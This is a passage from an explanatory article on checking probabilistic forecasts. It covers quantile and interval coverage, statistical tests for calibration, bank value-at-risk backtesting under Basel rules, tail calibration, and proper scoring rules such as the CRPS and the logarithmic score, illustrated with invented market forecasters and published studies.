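Real returns usually produce the opposite error, because extreme days are more common than a normal distribution implies. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 daily returns with heavy-tailed shocks and changing volatility, using settings typical of financial data. They evaluated a forecaster who gave the same normal distribution, with the correct overall mean and standard deviation, for each of the last 4,000 days. The histogram had what they called a butterfly shape, with a bump in the middle and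 a wing at each edge. More returns were close to zero or extreme than the forecast implied, and fewer were in between. The coverage curve of such a forecaster starts above the diagonal, falls below it before the median, crosses above it at the median, and falls below it again near the top.

Podsztavek and colleagues note that bias and wrong spread are easy to recognise on their own, but that combinations may be impossible for an inexperienced reader to interpret. They trained a small neural network on artificial PIT histograms with known causes, then used it to estimate the true distribution from a histogram. In one test, the network recovered the two peaks in the data even though the forecasting model could produce only single-peaked distributions. A curve on the diagonal is easier to misread, because seriously flawed forecasts can also produce one.

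### What interval coverage hides

Many studies report the coverage of central prediction intervals instead of single quantiles. An interval coverage plot puts the stated probability of the interval on one axis and the share of outcomes inside it on the other. Forecasts that are too wide are above the diagonal at every level, and forecasts that are too narrow are below it. This is simpler to read than a curve that crosses the diagonal, but it contains less information. If C(p) is the coverage of the p-quantile, then

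coverage of the central 80% interval = C(90%) − C(10%).

An error that raises both terms by the same amount cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The table gives the interval coverage for all four normal forecasters.

| Central interval | Correct | Narrow | Wide | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 26% | 82% | 49.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 48% | 99% | 80.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 99.9% | 90.2% |

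On the coverage plot, Shifted is practically indistinguishable from Correct. Its 80% interval runs from −1.88% to +3.88%, and 17% of returns fall below it and 3% above, when 10% should fall on each side. The extra returns below almost exactly offset the shortfall above. Shifted's slightly larger standard deviation compensates for its wrong mean at every level, so its interval coverage is never more than 0.3 percentage points from the stated probability.

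Shifted would fail the simple check on price rises, since it gives a 67% chance of a rise when the true chance is 50%. Narrow would pass that check, but the quantile coverage plot shows that both forecasters are miscalibrated.

The difference between the two sides can matter in practice. Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, studied hourly data from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas power grid. A grid operator forecasts the next day's net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. It then schedules upward reserve in case net load turns out higher than the forecast, and downward reserve in case it turns out lower. The two reserves form a prediction interval around the forecast. The study's target was 90% coverage, with misses in 5% of hours on each side.

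The researchers fitted a model of the 5% and 95% quantiles to data from 2022 and 2023, refitted it every month, and tested it on 2024 and 2025. Without correction, net load fell outside the downward reserve in 4.95% of hours and outside the upward reserve in 9.27%, for a total coverage of 85.8%. Two methods that adjust the interval using its recent errors raised total coverage to between 90.3% and 90.5%, which meets the 90% target. But the downward reserve then fell short in about 3.3% of hours and the upward reserve in about 6.4%, when each should fall short in 5%. Over a year, the upward reserve would be too small in roughly 560 hours, where the target allows about 440.

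This happened because both methods move the two ends of the interval outwards by the same number of megawatts. The downward side had been about right and became too large, while the upward side remained too small. A version that corrects each side separately had miss rates of 4.60% and 4.85%. It needed an average of 8,571 megawatts of reserve, compared with 8,542 for the equivalent method with a single correction, so it mostly moved reserve from one side to the other. Upward shortages are probably worse, because in severe cases the operator may need to cut off customers, whereas a surplus more often means wasting wind or solar power.

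*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) found a similar imbalance in simulations on data with a long lower tail. It tested standard conformal intervals, whose width comes from the size of past errors. Too many outcomes fell below the intervals and too few fell above. Calibrating each tail separately corrected the lower tail but made the intervals slightly wider.

### Two forecasting models, level by level

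Time-series foundation models learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Many output quantiles directly, so their coverage is easy to count. In *MORPHEUS-2.0*, Aakriti, Cherukumalli and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of their own model on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks in areas such as energy, transport and sales. They used the nine levels from 10% to 90% and weighted each task equally.

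Morpheus-2.0's central 60% interval contained 34.3% of the outcomes and its central 80% interval contained 49.3%. Coverage was too high at every level below the median and too low at every level above it, which is the pattern of a distribution that is too narrow. These figures are close to Narrow's, whose intervals would contain 33% and 48%. If the outcomes were normal, both of Morpheus-2.0's figures would imply that its spread was a little over half what it should be.

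The misses seem to be split slightly unevenly between the two sides of the 80% interval. The interval contained 49.3% of outcomes, and an even split of the other 50.7% would put coverage at the 10% and 90% levels about 15.4 points from the diagonal. The largest gap at any level was 16.8 points. If that gap is at the 10% or 90% level, about 27% of outcomes missed on that side and 24% on the other. This imbalance is small compared with the error in the interval's width.

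Morpheus-2.0's median forecasts had an average error 31.5% lower than that of a simple rule that repeats the value from one season earlier, and they were slightly more accurate than those of Chronos-2, a larger model of the same type. Judging the model by its medians alone would not reveal that its 80% intervals miss the actual value half of the time.

Aakriti and colleagues also built a larger version, Morpheus-2.0 Multiscale, which combines the predictive distributions of five such models. Where the five disagree, the combined distribution is wider than a typical member's. Its 60% and 80% intervals contained 53.1% and 75.7% of outcomes, and the largest gap at any level fell to 5.2 points. The intervals are still slightly too narrow, more so for long forecasts, where the 80% interval contained 73.8% of outcomes, than for short ones, where it contained 76.9%.

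A coverage plot for the t0 model looks much closer to the diagonal. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) checked t0-alpha, the smaller of their two models, at eleven levels on the same 97 tasks. When they pooled all the forecasts, 50.0% of outcomes fell below the median, and coverage at every level was within 1.4 points of the stated one. The intervals were slightly too narrow: the one from the 10% to the 90% quantile contained 78.4% of outcomes instead of 80%, and the one from the 25% to the 75% quantile contained 47.8% instead of 50%.

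The 50.0% coverage at the median depends on how the researchers averaged. Pooling gives the most weight to the tasks with the most forecasts. When each dataset counted equally, coverage was 0.4 to 2.5 points too low at every level from 20% up, which means that the model's quantiles were too low. The datasets with few forecasts caused this, and they hardly affect the pooled average. For a user with a small dataset, the equally weighted results are more useful than the 50.0%.

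The largest error was outside the range of levels in the main check. T0-alpha learned only five quantiles, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Its software interpolates between these levels, which worked well, but any request below 10% returned the 10% quantile. A user who asked for the 1% quantile received a value that 10.9% of outcomes fell below, instead of 1%. On the plot, the curve is flat beyond the 10% and 90% levels. Meyer and colleagues then added exponential tails beyond those levels without retraining the model, which reduced coverage at the 1% level to 1.6% and changed nothing between 10% and 90%.

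In a comparison of four models on a subset of twelve tasks, Chronos-2 did well at the extreme quantiles. It had learned quantiles down to the 1% level, and 0.9% of outcomes fell below its 1% quantile and 98.4% below its 99% quantile. But its central 80% interval contained only 74.4% of outcomes, against 79.8% for t0-alpha. The whole shortfall is at the lower end of the interval, because 15.8% of outcomes fell below the 10% quantile, while 90.2% (15.8% + 74.4%) fell below the 90% quantile, which is almost exactly right. Interval coverage alone doesn't show which end is wrong, and widening the interval on both sides would correct the 10% quantile but make the 90% quantile too high.

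## Telling miscalibration from chance

Chronos-2's 80% interval contained 74.4% of outcomes. Chance could easily explain that shortfall over 30 independent forecasts, but not over 10,000.

The arithmetic is that of a biased coin. If a forecaster is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the number that fall below the p-quantile over n forecasts follows a binomial distribution, and the observed coverage has a standard error of

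√(p(1 − p)/n).

The same formula works for an interval, with p as its stated probability. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Stated probability | 25 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts | 10,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

With 100 forecasts, the observed coverage of a calibrated 80% interval has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so anything from 72% to 88% is within ordinary chance variation.

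Large calibration errors can be detected with few forecasts. Narrow's 80% interval contains 48% of returns. Over 25 days, a calibrated forecaster's 80% interval contains 20 returns on average, with a standard error of 2, while Narrow's contains 12. The count is 15 or fewer 1.7% of the time for a calibrated forecaster and about 92% of the time for Narrow. Small errors take more forecasts to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. T0-alpha's 80% interval contained 78.4% of outcomes, and it takes 2,500 independent forecasts for that gap of 1.6 points to equal two standard errors.

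### Reading the whole curve at once

The standard error applies to one level chosen in advance. Searching a whole coverage plot for the worst point amounts to running many tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, considers ten levels, each tested with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the tests were independent, a calibrated forecaster would fail at least one of them 40% of the time. The tests share the same outcomes, so the true rate is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

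One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the ten tests. It is stricter than necessary, because coverage at 40% and coverage at 50% depend on nearly the same outcomes and tend to err together. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes this into account. It finds the largest vertical gap between the coverage curve and the diagonal, at any level, and rejects calibration if the gap exceeds

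√(ln(2/α)/(2n)),

where α is the false-alarm rate. For α = 5%, the limit is 13.6 points with 100 forecasts and 7.1 points with 365. Drawing lines that far above and below the diagonal gives a joint band, and a calibrated forecaster's whole curve stays inside it at least 95% of the time. This is also a test of whether the PIT values are uniform.

A folded version tests interval coverage instead. It replaces each PIT value u with v = |2u − 1|, which measures how far the outcome was from the forecast median. A PIT value of 0.07 becomes 0.86, so the outcome lies on the edge of the central 86% interval. An outcome is inside the central interval of probability λ exactly when v is at most λ, so the cumulative distribution of v is the interval coverage curve.

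The choice between the two versions matters a lot. The table shows how many forecasts it takes for the 5% band to shrink to the size of each forecaster's largest long-run gap.

| Forecaster | Largest gap, quantile coverage | Forecasts needed | Largest gap, interval coverage | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16.1 points | 71 | 32.3 points | 18 |
| Shifted | 19.1 points | 50 | 0.25 points | about 300,000 |
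| Student's t | 2.6 points | 2,800 | 5.1 points | 700 |

When a forecast's spread is wrong, folding adds together the errors on the two sides of the median, so the test needs only a quarter as much data as it would without folding. When the location is wrong, these errors cancel, and the folded test can hardly detect the problem.

Valentin considers this insensitivity an advantage for safety engineers. He tested a simple forecaster of daily maximum temperature on the 365 days of 2016. The ordinary test rejected it, with a p-value of 0.001, because its forecasts had a small bias. The forecaster passed a folded test that checked only for intervals that were too narrow and tolerated a shortfall of 2 points. He argues that a safety engineer could accept the model on that basis, while a forecasting scientist would send it back for retraining. Accepting it is reasonable if errors in both directions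 are equally harmful. Someone who cares about one side, such as a bank worried about losses, should not rely on the folded test, because Shifted would pass it even with 17% of returns below its 10% quantile.

The tolerance deals with the opposite problem, too much data. In the invented market, a forecast with a standard deviation of 1.94% instead of 2% is fine for nearly any purpose. But after about 2,200 days the error reaches two standard errors, and with enough days any test will reject the forecast. A user who can accept a gap of 2 points has to build that tolerance into the test.

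### Testing while the data come in

All these limits assume that the tester fixed the number of forecasts beforehand, which few people do. A weather service or a trading desk looks at its record every week, and is likely to stop and report a problem when the record looks bad. If a tester checks a growing sample ten times at equal intervals, using the ordinary 5% limit each time, a calibrated forecaster will fail at least one check about 19% of the time.

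Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve this with e-values, which can be understood as bets. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster each day, at odds that are fair if the forecaster is calibrated. In that case, the sceptic's capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The sceptic can therefore check the capital every day and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20.

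Suppose the sceptic suspects that Narrow's 80% interval contains only 50% of returns. Each hit multiplies the capital by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each miss by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Against a calibrated forecaster, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. Against Narrow, the capital typically grows 29% a day and passes $20 after about two weeks.

Arnold and colleagues let the sceptic learn what to bet on from past PIT values, and applied the method to forecasts for 22 German weather stations, starting in 2009. For the next day's wind gusts at Schwerin, the PIT histogram of the whole period looks close to uniform, and the sceptic ends with almost nothing. But at the end of 2011 the sceptic's capital had exceeded $10 million, which has a probability of at most one in ten million if the forecaster is calibrated. The forecasts were biased throughout, and the direction of the bias reversed at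 that point. The earlier and later errors cancelled out in the histogram, and the sceptic lost the money by continuing to bet on the old bias. A falling e-value is therefore not evidence that a forecaster has become calibrated.

Being able to stop at any time reduces a test's power only slightly. In simulations with 360 forecasts, the e-values detected errors about as often as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They were better at detecting a wrong spread and worse at detecting a bias. Detection can still be slow. Valentin monitored a simulated robot that tracked its own position without allowing for a steady drift. Even when he doubled the drift, the alarm went off within 500 steps in only 9 of 20 runs.

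### Forecasts that share their luck

The binomial formula assumes that forecasts are independent. If ten shares belong to the same market, a crash can put all of them below their 10% quantiles on the same day. With m forecasts per day and a correlation of ρ between their hits, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten shares and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The 1,000 forecasts made over 100 days then contain as much information as 270 independent ones, and the usual band is about half as wide as it should be.

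Overlap in time has the same effect. A forecaster who predicts the next ten days' return every day makes 250 forecasts a year, but they cover only 25 separate ten-day periods. Arnold and colleagues note that this dependence appears even when the forecasts are calibrated, because the forecaster issues the next forecasts before learning the outcomes of the earlier ones. For forecasts h days ahead, they split the record into h series whose forecasts are h days apart, bet on each series separately and average the results. This method is valid but has less power to detect miscalibration.

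If the 13,346 forecasts in the survey of finance executives were independent, the standard error of the hit rate for an 80% interval would be 0.35 points. But the executives in each survey all forecast the same return, and the returns in surveys three months apart overlapped by nine months. In the worst case, forty surveys contain about ten independent outcomes, and the standard error is nearly 13 points. Chance still doesn't plausibly explain the executives' 36% hit rate, since a calibrated forecaster would have four or fewer hits out of ten less than 1% of the time.

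### Banks and the 1% quantile

Data are scarcest in the tails. On average, daily returns should fall below a calibrated 1% quantile on 2.5 days in a trading year of 250, and the standard error of that count is 1.6.

Bank regulation relies on this count. A bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on one day in a hundred, which is the 1% quantile of its profit and loss with the sign reversed. Backtesting compares past values-at-risk with what the bank then earned or lost, and a day when the loss exceeds the value-at-risk is called an exception, or breach.

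The standard test of the count comes from Paul Kupiec, who published it in 1995. For k breaches in n days and a stated probability p, it calculates

LR = 2 × [k ln(k/(np)) + (n − k) ln((n − k)/(n(1 − p)))]

and rejects the model at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. For 250 days and p = 1%, six breaches give 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the model fails at seven. It also fails with no breaches at all, which give 5.0. The 3.84 limit is an approximation for large samples, and a year is not large. An accurate model has no breaches in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the real false-alarm rate is 9.5%.

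The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, uses a simpler rule in its *Internal models approach*. A bank that calculates its capital requirement with its own model counts its breaches over the last 250 trading days. Four or fewer put it in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier on the capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 with the number of breaches in the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

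The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. It tabulates the binomial probabilities for 250 independent days, which give the following chances of landing in each zone.

| True chance of a breach | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
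| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. Rejecting models at five breaches would fail an accurate model in 10.8% of years, and in 43.9% of years it would pass a model whose true breach rate is 2% instead of 1%. Distinguishing those two rates with reasonable reliability takes about 1,000 days, or four years. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the bank's figure is really its 2% quantile. For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is about 13% further out, which matches the increase from the base multiplier of 1.50 to the first amber multiplier of 1.70.

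The rule is much looser for a single trading desk. A desk loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 breaches at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. By the 99% test alone, a desk with a true breach rate of 5% at that level would pass 52% of the time.

### What a bank can get wrong and still pass

The rule counts breaches without regard to when they happen. If a bank has four breaches in a year, on four consecutive days, it is in the green zone, just as it would be if they were months apart, but its model evidently did not react when the market became turbulent. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen published a test for such clustering. It compares the frequency of breaches on days that follow a breach with their frequency on other days, which should be equal. The test has the same 3.84 limit as Kupiec's. Four consecutive breaches give 23.5, and four isolated ones give 0.1.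 Because the test checks only the previous day, it would miss breaches that came every other day.

The size of the breaches does not matter either. A bank with a value-at-risk of $10 million has three breaches whether it loses $11 million or $100 million on each of three days. The omission is odd because the capital requirement itself uses expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile.

The backtest also does not penalize caution, though caution raises the bank's capital requirement. Wide would have no breaches in almost every year and stay in the green zone, while Narrow would have about 30 a year and be in the red zone. The bank-wide test checks only one quantile, so errors elsewhere in the distribution do not affect it. Basel allows banks to test other levels voluntarily.

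Few banks may end up facing this test in its current form. It is part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), a reform that each jurisdiction has to write into its own law. According to AFME (2026), an association of European banks and other financial firms, the European Union's version starts on 1 January 2027, with a multiplier that offsets any increase in capital requirements until the end of 2029. Reuters calls this a delay in *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026), and notes that EU governments and the European Parliament had six months from June to veto it. The American proposal had no implementation deadline in May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

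Banks can also avoid the backtest by using the regulators' standardised formula instead of their own models. BMO and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, both did so (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect planned changes to increase the use of models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

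### How often, and by how much

A joint band is still too loose in the tails because it is equally wide at every level. With 365 forecasts it allows a gap of 7 points, so coverage at the 1% level could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. The Student's t forecaster, whose 1% quantile is far too low, takes about 2,800 days to fail the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Counting breaches at the 1% level reveals the error in about 300 days, because a calibrated forecaster has only a 5% chance of going 300 days without a breach.

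Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, go further and define calibration for extreme outcomes alone. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, give a version for a fixed threshold t, such as a loss of 4%. It has two conditions:

- Occurrence: the share of outcomes above t equals the average forecast probability of exceeding t.
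- Severity: among the outcomes y that exceed t, the values of (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)) are uniform between 0 and 1. These are PIT values for the part of the forecast beyond the threshold.

The Student's t forecaster fails both. It gives a 4.8% chance of losing more than 4% in a day, when the true chance is 2.3%. It also forecasts that 38% of those losses will exceed 6%, when only 6% of them do.

A forecast can meet one condition and fail the other. A forecaster who doubles the true probability of every loss above 4% gets occurrence wrong but severity exactly right. For the reverse, Allen and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows how often calm and turbulent conditions occur but guesses at random which one applies today. The forecast probability of exceeding t is right on average. But most extreme outcomes happen in turbulent conditions, when the forecaster has often guessed calm, so they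 are much larger than the forecasts imply. A bank using these forecasts could be ruined by a single breach even if it had the right number of breaches. For a forecaster who repeats the same forecast every day, as Correct, Narrow and Wide do, checking occurrence at higher and higher thresholds is enough.

Calibration at every quantile does not imply tail calibration, because it averages over all forecasts, so errors on days with extreme outcomes can cancel errors on other days. Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of model for UK wind speeds, from simple parametric ones to flexible generative ones, and none was calibrated in the tail. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training improved the forecasts of extreme winds but worsened overall calibration.

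## Why a forecaster that gets one event rate right can score poorly

To decide whether a trade-off like Wessel and colleagues' is worthwhile, we need a penalty for each error, which coverage does not provide. Coverage does not measure how far outcomes miss a quantile, and it gives a separate figure for every level. A scoring rule assigns a single penalty, S(F, y), to a forecast F and an outcome y. We can then rank forecasters by their average penalty over many days, with lower being better.

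### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true distribution G cannot reduce the expected penalty by stating anything else. When y is a draw from G, this means

expected S(G, y) ≤ expected S(F, y) for every forecast F.

The rule is strictly proper if every forecast other than G does worse. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general condition in 1956.

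Some sensible-looking rules fail this condition. One rewards forecasters with the probability density they gave to the outcome, which is the slope of F at y. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score and show that it is improper. In the invented market, Correct would earn an average reward of 0.141 and Narrow 0.178, so a forecaster who knew the true distribution would earn more by reporting Narrow's forecast.

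These four rules are proper:

| Rule | What it scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | a probability for a yes/no event | (stated probability − outcome)², with the outcome coded 1 or 0 |
| Pinball loss | a quantile q at level p | p × (y − q) if y is above q; (1 − p) × (q − y) if it is not |
| CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) | a whole distribution F | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at or below x, and 0 otherwise |
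| Logarithmic score | a density f | −ln f(y) |

The CRPS and the logarithmic score are strictly proper for whole distributions, under mild conditions. The other two scores depend on only part of a distribution, so a forecast that is right in that part gets the same expected score as the true distribution. For example, Correct, Narrow and Wide each give a price rise a probability of 0.5, so each gets a Brier score of 0.5², or 0.25, whether the price rises or falls.

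### Adding up the Brier score over every threshold

The CRPS extends the Brier score from an event at one threshold to the events at every threshold. For any threshold x, the forecast gives probability F(x) to the event that the return is at or below x, and the Brier score for that event is (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})². The integral in the table adds up these scores over all thresholds to give the CRPS.

If G is the true distribution, the expected Brier score at threshold x is

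G(x) × (1 − G(x)) + (F(x) − G(x))².

The first term is the same for every forecaster, because it measures how unpredictable the event is. The second is the penalty for stating F(x) when the true probability is G(x). The table gives their sum at a few thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| −1% | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.222 |
| −2% | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.156 |
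| −4% | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| −6% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

The scores at positive thresholds are the same by symmetry. If we add the scores at every whole percentage point from −12% to +12%, treating each as a slice one point wide, we get 1.13 for Correct, 1.22 for Narrow and 1.31 for Wide. The exact integrals agree to two decimal places.

A forecaster who gives the right probability of a price rise gets no extra penalty at the 0% threshold, but this doesn't lower the total penalty, because a single threshold has zero width. Narrow and Wide are wrong at every other threshold, and the total includes all of those errors.

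### The same total from the quantiles

The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over every quantile level. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) credits this form to Laio and Tamea. We can see why the two forms are equal by adding up the same penalties in a different order.

When the quantile q at level p is above the outcome y, the pinball loss is (1 − p) × (q − y), or 1 − p for each unit of distance from y to q. At any value x above y, the levels that contribute to the loss are those whose quantiles are above x, which run from F(x) to 1. Integrating 2 × (1 − p) over these levels gives (1 − F(x))², which is the Brier score at threshold x when the outcome is below x.

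The same reasoning works for a step at a value x below y. Each level p from 0 to F(x) contributes 2p, and these contributions add up to F(x)², which is again the Brier score at x. So the two totals are equal, and the factor of 2 cancels the ½ in the area of each triangle.

A forecaster can therefore lose points under either description. Narrow's median is right, so its pinball loss at the 50% level is as low as possible. But that is only one of infinitely many levels, just as zero is only one of infinitely many thresholds.

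### How the forecasters score

Gneiting and Raftery give a form of the CRPS that is easier to calculate. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast,

CRPS = expected |X − y| − ½ × expected |X − X′|.

The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, and the second lowers the score by an amount that grows with the forecast's spread. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. For a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation s in the invented market, the expected CRPS is √(2/π) × √(s² + 4) − s/√π. The expected logarithmic score is ½ ln(2πs²) + 2/s².

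| Forecaster | Brier score for a price rise | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.250 | 1.13 | 2.11 |
| Narrow | 0.250 | 1.22 | 2.92 |
| Wide | 0.250 | 1.31 | 2.43 |
| Shifted | 0.279 | 1.26 | 2.22 |
| Student's t | 0.250 | 1.13 | 2.15 |

The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, here percentage points of return. Forecasting the single value 0% every day would score 1.60, which is worse than even Wide's score.

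Shifted is the only one of the five forecasters wrong about how often the price rises, and it would rank last by Brier score for price rises. Yet it has a better logarithmic score than both Narrow and Wide, and a better CRPS than Wide.

The Student's t forecaster has much too heavy tails, but its CRPS is only 0.4% higher than Correct's, because the CRPS squares the small gaps between the two curves. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this as a general limitation. For any given distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is as close as you like to that of the first. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster gets rare losses right.

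### Why the rules disagree about Narrow and Wide

Narrow beats Wide on the CRPS but loses to it on the logarithmic score. Both results are valid, because a proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

The logarithmic score depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. A fall of 6% is six of Narrow's standard deviations from the mean, where the density of a normal distribution is tiny, so Narrow scores 18.9 on that day, while Correct scores 6.1 and Wide 3.4. Narrow's score worsens without limit as the return moves further from the mean. Wide never scores more than 0.69 worse than Correct, and the gap is that large only on days when the return is zero.

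The CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the size of the miss, so on the same day it is 5.4 for Narrow, 4.9 for Correct and 4.0 for Wide. The score depends more on how much of the range of returns a forecast gets wrong. The extra CRPS is the sum of the squared gaps between F and G over all returns. Wide's gaps are the same size as Narrow's but stretch over twice as many percentage points, so its extra CRPS is exactly twice as large, 0.18 against 0.09.

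Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS favours a forecast that divides the true spread by some factor over one that multiplies it by the same factor. This holds for distributions of any shape, as long as the CRPS is finite. They find that the logarithmic score usually favours the wider forecast, including for normal distributions, but favours the narrower one for a few families.

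The result depends on what counts as an equal error. Halving the standard deviation from 2% to 1% and doubling it to 4% are equal errors as ratios. If we instead compare errors of one percentage point, a forecaster who states 3% gets an extra CRPS of 0.06, while Narrow, who states 1%, gets 0.09. This may be why Bosse and colleagues describe the CRPS as treating overconfidence and underconfidence alike. They agree that the logarithmic score is far harsher on overconfidence, and they suggest it for problems such as forecasting the need for hospital beds, where being too cautious is better than being too confident.

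The choice of scoring rule can change real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues used the logarithmic score and the CRPS to rank the top ten forecasters in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths from many research teams. A combination of the teams' forecasts came first under both rules. A model called CovidComplete came sixth under the logarithmic score and second under the CRPS, while one from the consultancy Oliver Wyman came fourth under the logarithmic score and eighth under the CRPS. In general, forecasters with relatively wide distributions did at least as well under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS.

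A forecaster who knows which scoring rule will apply may also adjust the forecast to suit it. Suppose the market's standard deviation is equally likely to be 1% or 4%, and the forecaster has to state a normal distribution. The best standard deviation to state is 2.9% under the logarithmic score but 2.3% under the CRPS. An equal mixture of the two normal distributions, which is what the forecaster actually believes, would be best under both scores, but the format does not allow it.

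### What a wrong quantile costs

Scores are easier to interpret when they correspond to money. Suppose a shop sells an item for $10 that costs $1 to make, and unsold items are worthless. Running short by one item loses $9 of profit, and having one too many loses $1. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. The shop should increase its order q while the expected gain from one more item, $9 × (1 − F(q)), is greater than the expected loss, $1 × F(q). These are equal when F(q) = 0.9, so the shop should order the 90% quantile of demand.

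In general, the best quantile level is the cost of running short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having stock left over. For a shop with price p and production cost c, this is 1 − c/p, as in *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021). Economists call this stocking decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

The shop's expected loss is also 10 times the expected pinball loss at the 90% level, which adds 0.9 for each unit of shortage and 0.1 for each unit of surplus. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) uses this relationship to train forecasting models for stock control.

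Now suppose that monthly demand is normally distributed with an average of 10,000 items and a standard deviation of 200 items, or 2%. The three forecasters' distributions for returns can then serve as forecasts of the percentage by which demand will differ from its average. If the shop uses Correct's 90% quantile, it orders 10,256 items and loses an average of $351 a month to surpluses and shortages. With Narrow, it orders 10,128 items and loses $444, which is 26% more than with Correct. With Wide, it orders 10,513 items and loses $516, which is 47% more than with Correct.

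Other users need other quantiles. The table shows how much more they lose by relying on Narrow or Wide instead of Correct.

| Cost of a shortage relative to a surplus | Quantile needed | Extra cost with Narrow | Extra cost with Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| 9 | 90% | 26% | 47% |
| 99 | 99% | 171% | 75% |

A user of the median loses nothing with either forecaster. Wide causes larger losses than Narrow up to about the 96% quantile, and Narrow causes larger losses beyond it. A shop selling a snack and a hospital stocking a blood product may need different quantiles, so they could reasonably disagree about which forecaster is worse.

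### Which users a wrong probability hurts

Many decisions depend on a probability instead of a quantile. Meteorologists often use the cost-loss model, in which a user can pay C to avoid a loss L. The user should pay if the probability of the event is greater than C/L. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) uses this well-known result to connect forecast scores with economic losses.

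Suppose an investor will lose $100 if the share falls by more than 2% in a day, which has a true probability of 15.9%. Insurance against this costs $10. Correct and Wide both give a probability above 10%, so their users buy it. Narrow gives 2.3%, so its user declines and loses $15.90 on average. If the insurance costs $20, Wide's user still buys it and pays more than the expected loss, while the users of Correct and Narrow decline. At $50, none of them buys it, so the wrong forecasts cause no extra loss.

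A wrong probability therefore hurts only the users whose cost-loss ratio lies between the stated probability and the true one. If users' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average extra loss, as a share of L, is half the squared gap between the two probabilities, or half the extra Brier score. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) reports the corresponding result for the total value of a forecast. The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every threshold, so it sums over every kind of user and every event.

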